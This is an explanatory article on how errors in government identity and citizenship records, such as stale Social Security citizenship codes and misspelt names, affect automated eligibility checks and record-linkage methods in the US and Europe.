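# Errors in government identity and citizenship records and their effects on automated decisions

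## What identity and citizenship records are and how automated systems use them

Identity and citizenship records are the entries that governments keep about who people are and whether they are citizens, such as birth registrations, passport files, social security accounts and voter rolls. Agencies check them to decide who may vote, draw a benefit or hold a job, and much of this checking is now automated, sometimes for millions of people at once. Some records are wrong or missing because a clerk misspelt a name, an office never registered a birth, or nobody updated the file when a person became a citizen. Such an error can go unnoticed for decades, until an automated check uses the record and a citizen gets a letter questioning their right to vote.

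An entry that an agency keeps about a person for its own work is usually called an administrative record. It is normally based on a source document, such as a birth or naturalisation certificate, and should match it. The record and the document can disagree, and either can be factually wrong.

### Status and record

Citizenship is a legal status that people acquire by birth on a country's territory, by descent from a citizen parent, or by naturalisation, the procedure through which a foreigner becomes a citizen. Countries combine these routes differently, and in the United States the main one is birth on the territory. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) explains, the Supreme Court confirmed on 30 June 2026 that the Constitution guarantees citizenship to children born on US soil, including those whose parents are in the country temporarily or unlawfully. The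 Court held invalid an executive order that would have denied citizenship to children of such parents. Under that order, two children born in the United States could have had birth certificates in the same form even though only one was a citizen.

A record is evidence of citizenship status, and federal rules treat it that way. The Social Security Administration, which runs the national pension and disability programmes, lists documents that prove citizenship. It can also find that someone with none of these documents is a citizen, if they explain why the documents are missing and supply other information, such as when and where in the United States they were born, or that they have voted. The rule for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, provides for an affidavit giving the applicant's name, date of birth and place of US birth. The affidavit does not have to be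 notarised, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The same rule treats identity separately, so a school identification card with a photograph can establish who an applicant is but is not evidence of citizenship. A check can therefore identify the wrong person or get the right person's citizenship wrong.

Some citizens have no record of their citizenship. A comment hosted by the civil liberties group ACLU (2025) on a proposed federal election rule states that the states, not the federal government, register births, and that many citizens now of voting age were not registered when they were born. Others became citizens as children when a parent naturalised. They are full citizens, but federal immigration data often do not record the change, according to NPR's *The Trump administration still aims to make state citizenship lists* (2026).

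### Countries with a register and countries without

Several European countries keep a central population register. Denmark merged its municipal registers into a national one in 1968 and gives each registered person a ten-digit number. Belgium's municipalities maintain a national register with separate parts for settled residents and for other foreigners. Sweden's Tax Agency keeps the register there, which the Church of Sweden kept until 1991. Where registration is compulsory, residents usually have to report a move within days, so the state has a fairly current record of where people live. An official can check someone's status in a single entry. If that entry is wrong, the mistake reaches every agency that relies on the register, but it is clear which office has to correct it.

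NPR reports that the US federal government had never attempted a comprehensive list of American citizens before the present administration. *Identity, Citizenship, and the Limits of the American System*, an article in the homeland security trade publication HSToday, describes a patchwork of documents and processes that nobody intended as a single baseline for proving identity or citizenship.

Personal records in the United States are divided among federal agencies partly by choice. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes the public outcry over proposals in the 1960s for a federal data centre, which would have pooled many agencies' files and probably identified people by Social Security number. Congress held hearings and in 1974 passed the Privacy Act, which restricts the sharing of personal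 records between agencies. The Act also requires agencies to keep records accurate, timely and complete enough "to assure fairness to the individual". When Congress set rules for computer matching between agencies in 1988, it specified that they did not authorise a national data bank combining other agencies' records.

American agencies infer citizenship from files that exist for other reasons. The most important case is the Social Security number, which was created in the 1930s so that employers could report workers' earnings. The file behind it contains a name, a date and place of birth, and a citizenship code, which may be blank. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that people do not have to tell the Social Security Administration about a change of citizenship until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit. Someone who got a number as a foreign student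 and naturalised ten years later can therefore still appear as a noncitizen. Such a record is stale, meaning that it was correct when the agency made it but is now wrong. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which handles immigration, has its own files, but most citizens born in the United States have no identifying number in them.

The first attempt to turn these files into a list of citizens is an executive order of 31 March 2026, the White House's *Ensuring Citizenship Verification and Integrity in Federal Elections*. It directs DHS and the Social Security Administration to send each state's chief election official a list of confirmed citizens who will be old enough to vote at the next federal election. Because each state gets its own list, the agencies need to know where each person lives as well as their citizenship status. The Institute for Responsive Government (2026), an advocacy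 group, expects practical difficulties with such a list even under the best conditions. The government missed its own deadline of 4 September. At the end of that month the lists were still late, and a privacy group suing to stop them was arguing that the delay was no reason for the court to postpone its ruling, according to Newsroom America's *EPIC Urges Federal Court to Rule Swiftly* (2026).

### Why governments run the checks

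Officials check citizenship against these uneven files in large part because the law requires it. The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* sets out the duties on which the federal government relies. Each state must keep its voter registration records accurate and update them regularly. DHS must answer any federal, state or local agency that asks about a person's citizenship or immigration status for a lawful purpose. Since 1986, Congress has also required a system through which states can verify immigration status, because many public benefits are open only to citizens and certain groups of immigrants.

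Florida, Iowa, Indiana, Ohio and Texas went to court because, they said, the older federal system could not return meaningful results for most of their requests. The system required an immigration number, which states often do not know and people born as citizens do not have.

Fraud is another reason to compare the details on an application with those on file. An impostor who claims a benefit under someone else's name and number takes public money and may leave the number's real holder to deal with the consequences. The comparison is an obvious defence, and an agency that pays out large sums probably needs something like it.

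The checks can also benefit citizens, a point critics tend to overlook. When a search of existing files confirms that a person is a citizen, often within seconds, the person need not produce any documents. Novey, Rothschild and Hanmer's *Which U.S. citizens lack easy access to documentary proof of citizenship?* draws on a national survey of 2,386 adult citizens and finds that many, of all political identities, lack easy access to such proof. For them, a successful search is much easier than a rule requiring a birth certificate. But some of them also have out-of-date files, and they are asked for the documents anyway.

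### Four ways of using a record

The simplest use is to look a person up. The main American example is SAVE, the online service DHS uses to answer questions about citizenship and immigration status. In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court allowed the government to use the current version while litigation continues and described how it works. A state or local agency uploads details such as a name, a date of birth and all or part of a Social Security number. The system searches the Social Security files for a match. The agency then receives either confirmation that the person is a citizen or a request to resubmit with more information. If the agency never receives confirmation, it must ask the person for proof.

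Automated systems also link whole files. An election office might compare its voter roll with a list of people who told the motor vehicle department that they were not citizens, to find anyone who appears in both. This is easy if the two files share a reliable number. Often they don't, and someone has to decide whether the Maria Lopez on one list is the Maria G. Lopez on the other. Making that decision is called record linkage, and it is central to disputes such as the one over India's voter roll revision. Even a lookup requires some record linkage, because the system must find the right person's record before it can return anything.

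In scoring, an agency trains a statistical model on past cases. Each case has a label, the recorded answer that the model should predict, such as "fraudulent" or "genuine", or "citizen" or "noncitizen". Training finds combinations of details such as age, address and birthplace that tended to go with each label, and the model uses them to give every new case a score. A benefits office could use the scores to pick which applications its investigators open first. The applicants at the top of the list are there because they resemble earlier applicants labeled "fraudulent", and nobody has established anything about them.

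The newest use involves language models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and can read documents and write about them. A caseworker might ask one for the name and date on a scanned naturalisation certificate, or for a one-page summary of a long immigration file. This saves time, but the caseworker may then decide the case from the summary without opening the file, so a misread digit or an omitted page can determine the outcome.

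Scoring models and language models are artificial intelligence (AI) in the ordinary sense of the term. Linking is AI when an agency uses a trained model to weigh partial agreement between records, but not when it applies fixed rules, such as requiring the same surname and date of birth. A lookup is not AI, but it belongs in the same discussion because all four processes depend on the same entries, so one outdated record can affect them all.

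Suppose a woman naturalised in 2015, but her Social Security file still has the code for a noncitizen. A lookup fails to confirm her citizenship. A linking program attaches the old code to her entry on the voter roll. A language model summarising her file writes that she is a noncitizen, without indicating that the code is old. In each case the error affects only her. But if the agency uses her file to train a scoring model, she becomes an example of a noncitizen, and with enough examples like hers the model will give higher scores to other people of similar age and birthplace, including some whose records are correct.

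### Two kinds of mistake

All these systems can produce a flag, an output that marks someone as possibly ineligible, a noncitizen or an impostor. They can err by flagging someone who is eligible or by failing to flag someone who is not.

The burden of a wrong flag falls first on the person flagged. In October 2026 Washington's secretary of state told federal prosecutors that "many" US citizens were on a Justice Department list of suspected noncitizens, according to CBS News' *U.S. citizens included on Justice Department list of 400 alleged noncitizens* (2026). People wrongly flagged may have to find documents, take time off work and meet a deadline, and if the letter goes to an old address they may lose a registration or a benefit without knowing why. The Department of Justice objects that SAVE never labels anyone a noncitizen, that it only reports that it cannot confirm citizenship, and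 that the states decide what to do next. That describes the output fairly, and officials who read "not confirmed" as "noncitizen" are misreading it, but the flag still burdens the person flagged. The Supreme Court, while siding with the government on most points, accepted that a naturalised citizen in Louisiana with an outdated Social Security record would probably have had to supply further proof, and that having to take such steps is a legal injury.

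Failing to detect an ineligible person also harms others, though the harm is harder to see. In a benefit programme, the loss falls on taxpayers, or on other claimants if the budget is fixed. In an election, it falls on the other voters, who are not told that it has happened. Pingel (2026), in *President Trump's New Executive Order Makes American Elections More Secure*, presents this as the supporters' case for the citizenship lists, arguing that an illegal vote cancels out a lawful one. Officials can also face consequences, because the March 2026 order prioritises investigating and prosecuting those who issue federal ballots to ineligible people. A lawyer for the groups challenging the lists told NPR that this gives states a strong incentive to use them, whatever the quality of the data.

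An agency checking citizenship can flag citizens by mistake or miss noncitizens. Better records reduce both errors, but with a given set of records, the agency can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. If it flags everyone whose citizenship it cannot confirm, it will miss few noncitizens but flag many citizens. Flagging only people with recent and unambiguous evidence that they are not citizens has the opposite effect.

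Two measures of how often a system wrongly flags eligible people are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of all eligible people who are flagged, while the share of flags that are wrong is the share of flagged people who are eligible. In a hypothetical roll of 1,000,000 voters, 1,000 are ineligible, and a check catches 900 of them with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The check also flags 999 eligible people, so about 53 per cent of its flags are wrong. If only 100 voters were ineligible, a check with the same error rates would catch 90 of them and still flag about 1,000 eligible people, so about 92 per cent of its flags would be wrong. American voter rolls are probably closer to the second case, since past audits have found very few noncitizens casting ballots.

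## How errors get into the records and how common they are

The number of eligible people a check flags depends first on how many of the records it uses are wrong, and whose records they are. The best-documented file is the Numident, the Social Security Administration's master file of everyone who has ever had a Social Security number. Auditors have compared it with application forms and immigration files, and Census Bureau economists have compared it with survey answers. Most of the serious errors come from changes in people's lives that were never recorded in the file, and few come from typing mistakes.

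### Typing mistakes and wrong fields

A woman applying for a Social Security number gave her first name as Sabrina, but the agency recorded it as "Brina". Auditors ran the details from her form through the Basic Pilot, the forerunner of the E-Verify service that American employers use to check new staff. The system allowed for some differences in spelling, but it did not match these two names and could not confirm her details. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Accuracy of the Social Security Administration's Numident File* (2006) reports the case. Congress requested the audit when it was considering making such checks compulsory.

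A correctly spelt name can also be entered in the wrong field. European police and border authorities share a database called the Schengen Information System, in which they post alerts about wanted or missing people and lost documents. The European Court of Auditors' *EU information systems supporting border control* (2019) describes alerts in which someone had entered the first name as the surname. Searches that allow for misspellings do little to help find such a record, because the names are spelt correctly.

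Scanning avoids some of this typing, but only if the scanner can read the document. Scanners can read the chip in newer passports and the printed code in older ones. Most Italian identity cards had neither at the time of the European audit, so border guards had to type in the number. Software that reads ordinary print can also mistake one digit for another, especially on a worn or badly copied page.

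Some clerical mistakes put ineligible people on a list. Several county election offices in Texas found that their staff had registered people who had marked on the form that they were not citizens, according to FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026). Flagging these voters as noncitizens is correct, even though they answered the form truthfully.

### Blanks and invented values

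A clerk who lacks a piece of information can leave the field blank or, if the software requires an entry, type something to get past it. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases, searches every month for entries such as "UNKNOWN" that users have typed to avoid an automated control. Later users can see that information is missing if the field is blank or contains "UNKNOWN", but an invented value looks like real data.

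Many refugees, and many people from countries where few births are registered, know only roughly when they were born. Officials often record their birth date as 1 January of the estimated year because the form requires a day and a month, which makes the date look more precise than it is. Two men who share a common name and arrive together can end up with the same recorded birth date, and a program may then merge their files. If one of them later obtains a birth certificate and gives the true date to only one office, his records will no longer match.

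The European Court of Auditors found alerts with missing or incomplete birth dates, which made it hard to identify the person sought. A border guard who searches for a name can get hundreds of results, mostly about other people, and has to check them by hand. This delays innocent travellers and makes the real match easier to miss.

### Names that change or have several spellings

Marriage can leave a person with two surnames in government files for years. A woman may give her new name to the motor vehicle office and the election office but not to the Social Security Administration. A lookup under the new name may then fail, even though her citizenship has not changed. In December 2025 a group of state election chiefs warned DHS about this risk to married women, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?*. Women with jobs have a reason to report the change to the Social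 Security Administration. If the surname on an employer's wage report differs significantly from the one in the Numident, the agency cannot credit the earnings to the worker's account, and they will not count towards her pension until someone corrects the mismatch. A woman who married after retiring has much less reason to report the change.

A name originally written in Arabic, Cyrillic or Chinese has no single correct spelling in the Latin alphabet. The same man can be Mohammed on his visa and Muhamad on his driving licence without either clerk having made a mistake. American rules added to the variation by letting noncitizens, until December 2005, get a Social Security card in the name on an identity document even if their immigration document showed a different one.

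In a 2006 audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General found minor name differences in 13 of 810 records of citizens born in the United States, 167 of 810 records of foreign-born citizens, and 160 of 810 records of noncitizens. The rate was about one in five for each of the latter two groups, compared with one in sixty for citizens born in the United States. None of these differences caused a failed check, because the Basic Pilot allowed for small spelling differences. A system that required an exact match would have failed most of these people, nearly all of them immigrants.

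Fingerprints avoid the spelling problem. A 2018 report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency found that biometric data were usually accurate, while names and birth dates in the same group of systems sometimes were not, according to The Register's *It would totally help, EU told, if data we held on migrants* (2018). But a fingerprint search works only if the file contains fingerprints and the office is equipped to search them. When the central Schengen database first offered fingerprint searches, only ten countries said they were ready to use them.

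### Why older Social Security records often lack citizenship

The Social Security Administration needed to know whose earnings it was recording, and citizenship hardly mattered for that. From 1936 it issued numbers on the applicant's word alone. It first asked for evidence of identity in November 1971, and only from people aged 55 or over applying for their first number. From April 1974 it required noncitizens to document their age, identity and immigration status. In May 1978 it began to require evidence of age, identity and citizenship or immigration status from every applicant. Since September 2002 it has checked all immigration documents with DHS before giving a noncitizen a number.

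Even when the agency asked for proof, it did not always keep the answer. In a 2023 letter quoted by MALDEF, a Latino civil rights organisation, the agency's lawyers wrote that it "did not begin to consistently maintain citizenship information until 1981". The relevant date is when a person applied for a number, so the phrase "born before 1981", used by the League of Women Voters, which is suing over the government's use of the file, is only an approximation. Someone born in 1975 whose parents applied in 1985 should have a citizenship entry, while a woman who got her number in 1965 may have none, even if the file shows that she was born in Ohio.

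In *Understanding the Quality of Alternative Citizenship Data Sources for the 2020 Census*, Brown, Heggeness and colleagues (2018) linked the 2010 census to the Numident and found 57.6 million people with no citizenship entry, about a fifth of everyone they could link. About 7 million of them had died by 2017 or would be over 100 by 2020. By 2017 the Social Security Administration had filled in the entry for about 5.7 million others, listing about 99 per cent of them as citizens. Of the roughly 45 million who remained, 42.5 million had a US birthplace on file and 2.5 million had a foreign one.

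A blank citizenship field is therefore very weak evidence that someone is a noncitizen. An agency that accepts a US birthplace as sufficient can settle about 95 per cent of the remaining cases from the file. If it insists on an explicit citizenship code, tens of millions of native-born Americans will have to find proof of their citizenship. The problem should also shrink with time, because more than 90 per cent of parents now request a Social Security number at the hospital when their child is born, under a scheme the states have gradually introduced since 1987.

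The file is less useful for citizens born abroad. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research organisation, notes that Social Security data still cannot establish the citizenship of people such as the foreign-born children of American military personnel.

### Why a naturalised citizen stays listed as an alien

New citizens do not have to tell the Social Security Administration that they have naturalised until they next deal with the agency, and Brown and colleagues note that nobody else automatically reports it for them. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, for most of the file's history the agency updated a person's citizenship entry only after they visited a local office with proof. The Fair Elections Center, a voting rights group, quotes the agency as writing that the entry "merely represents a snapshot" of a person's citizenship status when they last dealt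 with the agency.

New citizens do have one practical reason to update the entry. Brown and colleagues point out that noncitizens' work permits expire and that E-Verify checks the Numident when someone starts a job. A naturalised citizen who changes employers may discover the old code quickly, but one who stays with the same employer or has retired may not learn of it until they get a letter about their voter registration. In Missouri, more than 70 county clerks complained in December 2025 that lists of suspected noncitizens included voters they had personally registered at naturalisation ceremonies.

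People who became citizens as children, through a parent's naturalisation, are even harder to find in the records. Under a law passed in 2000, they become citizens automatically, without taking an oath or applying. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the branch of DHS that handles naturalisation, learns of only some of these cases. Many families get the child a passport, which is cheaper than applying for a citizenship certificate. If they do neither, the government may have a record of the child as an immigrant and no later record of citizenship.

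Immigration files can fill some of these gaps, but they have gaps too. USCIS told the Census Bureau that its electronic naturalisation records were up to date from 2001, incomplete from 1988 to 2000 and did not cover earlier years. A man who naturalised in 1985 could therefore be listed as an alien in the Social Security file and be missing from the immigration file that should correct it. Officials knew of the weakness in Social Security's citizenship data when they connected the Numident to SAVE. Internal DHS documents from July and September 2025, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes, warned that inaccuracies in the data "could cause incomplete or false results".

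### The 2006 audit of the Numident

The Inspector General's staff drew a random sample of 810 records from each of three groups: citizens born in the United States, citizens born abroad and noncitizens. They took the 2,430 records from one twentieth of the file, covering numbers issued between 1936 and November 2005. They compared each record with the original application form and, for people born abroad, with data from DHS or the State Department. They also ran most of the records through the Basic Pilot to see whether a discrepancy would change the answer an employer received.

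The table shows how many records in each group had a discrepancy serious enough to produce a wrong answer. "Possible death" means an agency record suggested the person had died, but the Basic Pilot still confirmed them.

| Group, as the file lists it | Records in the whole file | Name or birth date | Citizenship | Possible death | Total of 810 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens born in the US | 380 million | 4 | 0 | 23 | 27 (3.3%) |
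| Citizens born abroad | 8 million | 6 | 19 | 0 | 25 (3.1%) |
| Noncitizens | 46.5 million | 17 | 57 | 10 | 84 (10.4%) |

The SSA Office of the Inspector General estimated from the 136 discrepancies that 17.8 million of the file's 435 million records, or 4.1 per cent, could result in an employer receiving a wrong answer, with a margin of error from about 13 million to 22.6 million. The auditors still called the file "generally accurate", which seems fair for its original purpose, since only seven of the 136 discrepancies were mismatches between the file and the application form.

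All 57 citizenship errors in the noncitizen group were out-of-date records of people who had naturalised without telling the agency. Extrapolating from the sample gives about 3.3 million citizens whom the file listed as aliens. The auditors considered this estimate conservative because DHS could supply citizenship data for only 506 of the 810 people. The out-of-date records make up 11 per cent of those 506, but that rate may not hold for the other 304, many of whom could have been short-term visitors with no chance to naturalise.

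The file also had errors in the opposite direction. Of 810 people it listed as foreign-born citizens, 62 were not citizens according to DHS, which suggests about 616,000 such cases in the whole file. Most of the 62 were permanent residents with the right to work, so only 19 appear in the table. The agency had kept no copies of the documents people showed, and the auditors could not tell whether applicants had lied or staff had chosen the wrong code. Only four of the 62 errors were made after September 2002, when the agency started checking all immigration documents with DHS. Supporters of citizenship checks can reasonably point to this finding, because an agency that accepts every "citizen" code in the Numident will miss some noncitizens.

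The audit has limits that matter for anyone who quotes it today, as MALDEF did in 2025. The auditors checked whether the file agreed with other files, so a false statement that a clerk copied correctly in 1950 counted as accurate. They did not test the DHS data. Because the agency never deletes a number, the sample included people who had died or left the country decades earlier.

That last feature makes the 7 per cent rate of stale noncitizen entries a poor estimate of the rate among registered voters. Most people whom the Numident lists as noncitizens never try to register, and those who do must declare that they are citizens. So the share who have naturalised is probably far higher than 7 per cent among registered voters with a noncitizen code.

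### What the Census Bureau's comparisons add

Brown and colleagues also compared the Numident with answers to the American Community Survey, a large annual survey that asks about citizenship. The two sources differed on individuals' citizenship more often than earlier research had suggested. Many people whom the Numident listed as noncitizens said in the survey that they were citizens.

Stale records explain some of these conflicts, but probably not all. Most of the people concerned said that they had been citizens from birth or had naturalised long ago, so a short delay in updating the file cannot explain their cases. Brown and colleagues conclude that some noncitizens misreport their status, and that the records miss some naturalisations and capture others late. They cite a 1997 study in which Passel and Clark estimated that about three-quarters of people who claimed to have naturalised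 after less than five years in the country were probably not citizens. Survey answers and the Numident can therefore both be wrong, and settling a conflict between them requires a certificate.

The share of survey respondents whom the economists could not link to any citizenship record rose from 8.5 per cent in 2010 to 10.9 per cent in 2016. It was higher among minorities and among people living with a household they were not related to. Most of the unlinked respondents had given enough personal details for a match but did not appear in the files.

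Later Census Bureau work relies less on any single file. *Determination of the 2020 U.S. Citizen Voting Age Population (CVAP)*, a 2020 technical report, describes four ways to combine records, surveys and census data. *Estimating the U.S. Citizen Voting-Age Population (CVAP) Using Blended Survey Data* (2023) describes a method that uses records to fill in answers for households that did not respond. Both projects aimed to estimate population totals, in which some individual errors cancel out, but those errors can still affect the people whose records are wrong.

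The U.S. Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* (August 2026) reports over 24,000 noncitizens and over 128 million citizens among the 2020 voters analysed so far. It counted a voter as a noncitizen if some federal file showed noncitizen status and no file showed that the person had become a citizen by election day. Naturalisation and passport records corrected many outdated entries, clearing about 63,800 former green-card holders who had naturalised before voting.

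The method's weakness is that it counts citizens as noncitizens if their naturalisation left no trace in those files. *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations* (Richer, 2026) quotes this objection from Gabriel Sterling, who helped to investigate noncitizen voting in Georgia. Sterling notes that people who became citizens through their parents may have no record to check, and that the brief gives no false positive rate. The legal scholar Michael Morse, quoted in OPB's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026), observes that the reported rate, about 0.02 per cent of votes, is so small that outdated naturalisation records and mistaken links between files could account for it. Some of the 24,000 may well be noncitizens, but without an error rate nobody can say how many. The method could also miss other noncitizens, since it clears anyone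 with an undated "citizen" code from Social Security, and the 2006 audit found that some of those codes were wrong.

### European border databases

The European Court of Auditors examined five EU border systems. Its staff visited Finland, France, Italy, Luxembourg and Poland and received 951 replies to a survey of border guards. For the Schengen Information System, they could use eu-LISA's automated checks, which produced about 3 million quality warnings a month on an average of 82 million records.

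That is just under 4 per cent, close to the Numident figure, but the two numbers measure different things. A warning means only that an entry may not meet the system's quality rules. About three-quarters of the alerts in the database concern lost or stolen documents. The automated checks have no original form to compare an entry with, so a plausible but wrong birth date would pass them.

The number of warnings did not fall significantly over time. Data protection rules allowed eu-LISA to see totals for each country and type of alert but not the alerts themselves, so it could not tell whether a month's problems were new or left over from the month before. The country that entered an alert had to correct it, and neither eu-LISA nor the European Commission could force it to do so promptly. The European Court of Auditors also cites evaluations that found differences between the central database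 and the national copies in France and Poland, so a correction in one place had evidently not always reached the other.

### Why an average hides the people most affected

An overall error rate mostly reflects the largest group in a file. Native-born citizens hold about 87 per cent of the records in the Numident, so their records largely determine the 4.1 per cent average from the 2006 audit. Most of the discrepancies in their records involved possible deaths, which could help an impostor but would not stop a living citizen from passing a check.

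Excluding the possible deaths, the rate of serious discrepancies is 0.5 per cent for native-born citizens, 3.1 per cent for foreign-born citizens and 9.1 per cent for people whom the file lists as noncitizens. The overall rate falls to about 1.5 per cent. The noncitizen group has only 11 per cent of the records but two-thirds of the remaining errors. The native-born rate is imprecise because it is based on four faulty records, but the gap between the groups is far too wide to be due to sampling chance.

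Records that have needed more updates are more likely to contain errors. A man born in Ohio who has always had the same name may need only one correct entry. A woman who immigrated from Egypt, naturalised and then married needs a clerk to have spelled her Arabic name correctly and possibly several agencies to have updated her citizenship and surname. Older people can also be hard to verify because they registered to vote under earlier rules. When Utah wrote to 486 voters whose citizenship it could not immediately confirm, many of the 52 who replied were older people who had registered before the state required a driving licence or Social Security number.

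Official accuracy figures rarely show these differences. DHS staff who reviewed SAVE cases by hand verified the records correctly 98 per cent of the time in 2025, down from 99 per cent a year earlier, according to The Washington Times (2026). That figure covers only manual reviews, and it would be much the same whether the mistakes were spread evenly or fell almost entirely on naturalised citizens. Reporting by The Texas Tribune suggests the second pattern for SAVE as a whole, with persistent mistakes about people born outside the United States. To measure the error rate for naturalised citizens well, an agency has to sample them separately, because a random sample of a whole voter roll will contain too few of them.

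## Linking records that disagree

Spelling variants, invented birth dates and outdated entries matter most when a program decides whether two records describe the same person. If it misses a match, one person's records stay separate, so a woman's naturalisation file, for example, is never linked to her entry on the voter roll. A false merge combines two people's records, and one of them is then recorded with the other's immigration status. People whose names the program handles badly can be affected by both errors.

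### Exact matching, spelling distance and phonetic codes

An exact match requires the chosen fields to be identical, character for character. It takes little computing power, a judge can understand it, and it works well when both files have an accurate shared number. Without such a number, it misses true matches when one record has a hyphen, an accent or a middle name that the other lacks. The Social Security applicant whom the agency recorded as "Brina" would never match her own birth certificate. An exact match can also link the wrong people, because two people can share a name and a date of birth.

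String similarity measures allow for small differences between names. The best known, edit distance, counts the fewest single-letter insertions, deletions or changes needed to turn one name into the other, and the program accepts pairs below some limit. Another measure, Jaro-Winkler, gives a score from 0 to 1 and raises it when the first few letters agree, on the reasonable assumption that typists seldom get those wrong. This works poorly for names from another script, because the first letter often varies between spellings.

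Phonetic codes group names by sound. Soundex, which dates from 1918, keeps the first letter of a name, ignores the vowels and turns the next consonants into up to three digits. Consonants that sound similar share a digit. Soundex's rules reflect English pronunciation.

The table shows the results of both methods on variant spellings from West Bengal, a state in eastern India. The examples come from The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists, and from The Wire's *Who gets flagged as illogical* (2026). The last row has two unrelated surnames for comparison.

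| Names | Edits needed | Soundex codes | Same code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain, Hussain | 1 | H250, H250 | Yes |
| Chowdhury, Choudhary | 2 | C360, C360 | Yes |
| Tshering, Shering | 1 | T265, S652 | No |
| Xalxo, Khalkho | 4 | X420, K420 | No |
| Mohammed, Md | 6 | M530, M300 | No |
| Chattopadhyay, Chatterjee | 8 | C313, C362 | No |
| Smith, Sandhu (unrelated) | 4 | S530, S530 | Yes |

A limit of four edits would treat Xalxo and Khalkho as the same name, but also Smith and Sandhu. Soundex also matches Smith with Sandhu, and it separates Tshering from Shering, which differ by one letter. Neither method can match Mohammed with its standard abbreviation, Md, or Chattopadhyay with its anglicised form, Chatterjee. A table of known equivalents can, and it costs little, but somebody who knows the community has to compile it.

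Linking two rolls of a million people each involves a trillion possible pairs, far too many to examine closely. Programs therefore usually compare only records that share something, such as a birth year or a Soundex code, a method called blocking. If the shared field is wrong in one of the files, the program never compares the right pair, however accurate its later steps are.

### Weighing the fields together

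A clerk comparing two records worries more about a different birth year than a different street, because people move. In *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned the intuition that some differences matter more than others into a scoring method that agencies still use.

The method uses two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when the two records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because of typing mistakes, name changes and respellings. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people. A field that agrees adds log2(m/u) to the pair's score, and one that disagrees adds log2((1-m)/(1-u)), which is normally negative. Each additional point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

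If surname has m = 0.9 and u = 0.01, agreement adds log2(0.9/0.01), or about 6.5 points, and disagreement adds log2(0.1/0.99), or about -3.3. If clerks often respell the names of one group, the surname might agree in only 60 per cent of that group's true matches. Its m for that group is then 0.6, and disagreement should add log2(0.4/0.99), or about -1.3. A program that applies -3.3 to everyone therefore subtracts two points too many when a group member's surname has been respelled, which understates the odds of a match by a factor of four.

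Whether that changes the outcome depends on the other fields. If two files each list the same million people, a randomly chosen pair has odds of about one in a million of being a true match, so the fields must supply about 20 points to reach even odds. Suppose agreement on first name is worth 6.5 points and agreement on date of birth 13.2. If the surname agrees too, the total is 26.2 and a match is very likely. If the surname disagrees, the usual penalty gives a total of 16.4 and a match probability of about 8 per cent, while the correct penalty for the respelled group gives 18.4 and about 26 per cent. Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds, so that pairs above the upper one are accepted automatically, pairs below the lower one are rejected automatically, and a person reviews the rest. With the correct penalty, the pair might reach a reviewer instead of being rejected automatically.

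Common names cause the opposite problem. If a tenth of the people in a community share a surname, u is 0.1 for them, and agreement is worth only about 3.2 points even when m is 0.9. A program that awards the full 6.5 points will merge the records of different people. Many Muslim women in Bengal use Khatun or Begum as a last name, and clerks also spell many of their other names inconsistently. Average weights therefore produce both missed matches and false merges for these women.

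Agencies rarely have a set of pairs whose true status they know, so they generally estimate m and u from the files themselves. The estimates then mostly reflect the largest group, just as the overall error rate of the Numident mostly reflects native-born citizens. Splink, a free program from Britain's Ministry of Justice, can correct for some of this by giving less weight to agreement on a common name than on a rare one. Adjusting m for different groups takes more work, since someone has to check a sample of true matches from each group by hand.

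The basic method also assumes that, among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs, agreement in one field doesn't affect the chance of agreement in another. This assumption fails for families. A father and son with the same name and address agree in several fields because they are related, but the program counts each agreement as separate evidence that the records belong to one person. Their birth dates should distinguish them, unless one file lacks the date.

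### Trained models and language models

Another approach is to train a model on pairs of records that people have labelled as matching or not matching. The model can learn, for instance, that Sk usually stands for Sheikh. But it may need thousands of labelled pairs, and it will repeat any consistent mistakes the labellers made.

In *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2025), Peeters, Steiner and Bizer gave language models pairs of descriptions and asked whether both referred to the same thing. With few or no examples, the best language models performed about as well as older models trained on thousands, and better on unfamiliar items. No single wording of the question worked best for every model and dataset. The test pairs were mainly product listings and publications, so the results are weak evidence about linking people's records, where two records can look identical but belong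 to different individuals.

*Probabilistic Record Linkage Using Pretrained Text Embeddings* (Ornstein, 2025) combines two language models with a simpler statistical method, regression. One model converts each name into a list of numbers, with related names close together. The other labels a sample of pairs, and the regression uses those labels to estimate the probability that each pair matches. An agency can test these probabilities against pairs it has checked by hand, which is harder to do with yes-or-no answers.

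A language model trained on enough Indian text will probably recognise Banerjee and Bandopadhyay as forms of one surname, which should prevent some missed matches. But treating the two forms as equal also means that more records of different people will match by chance. Knowledge about names can't establish whether two records for A. Banerjee belong to the same man, so the agency needs another field, such as a full birth date or a reliable number.

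### Merged identities at the British Home Office

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, keeps immigration records in a database meant to gather everything about a person in one place. In March 2024 The Guardian reported, from leaked internal documents, that faults in the database had left more than 76,000 people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. The main fault, which the ministry called "merged identities", was that details of two or more people had become attached to each other. People affected could struggle to prove their right to work, rent a home or use the health service for free.

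One wrong link can damage many records. If a program joins record A to record B, and B to record C, it treats all three as one person, even if A and C have nothing in common. Every later document then goes into the combined file. To undo the merge, someone has to decide which person each photograph, visa and application belongs to, and some may not contain enough detail to tell.

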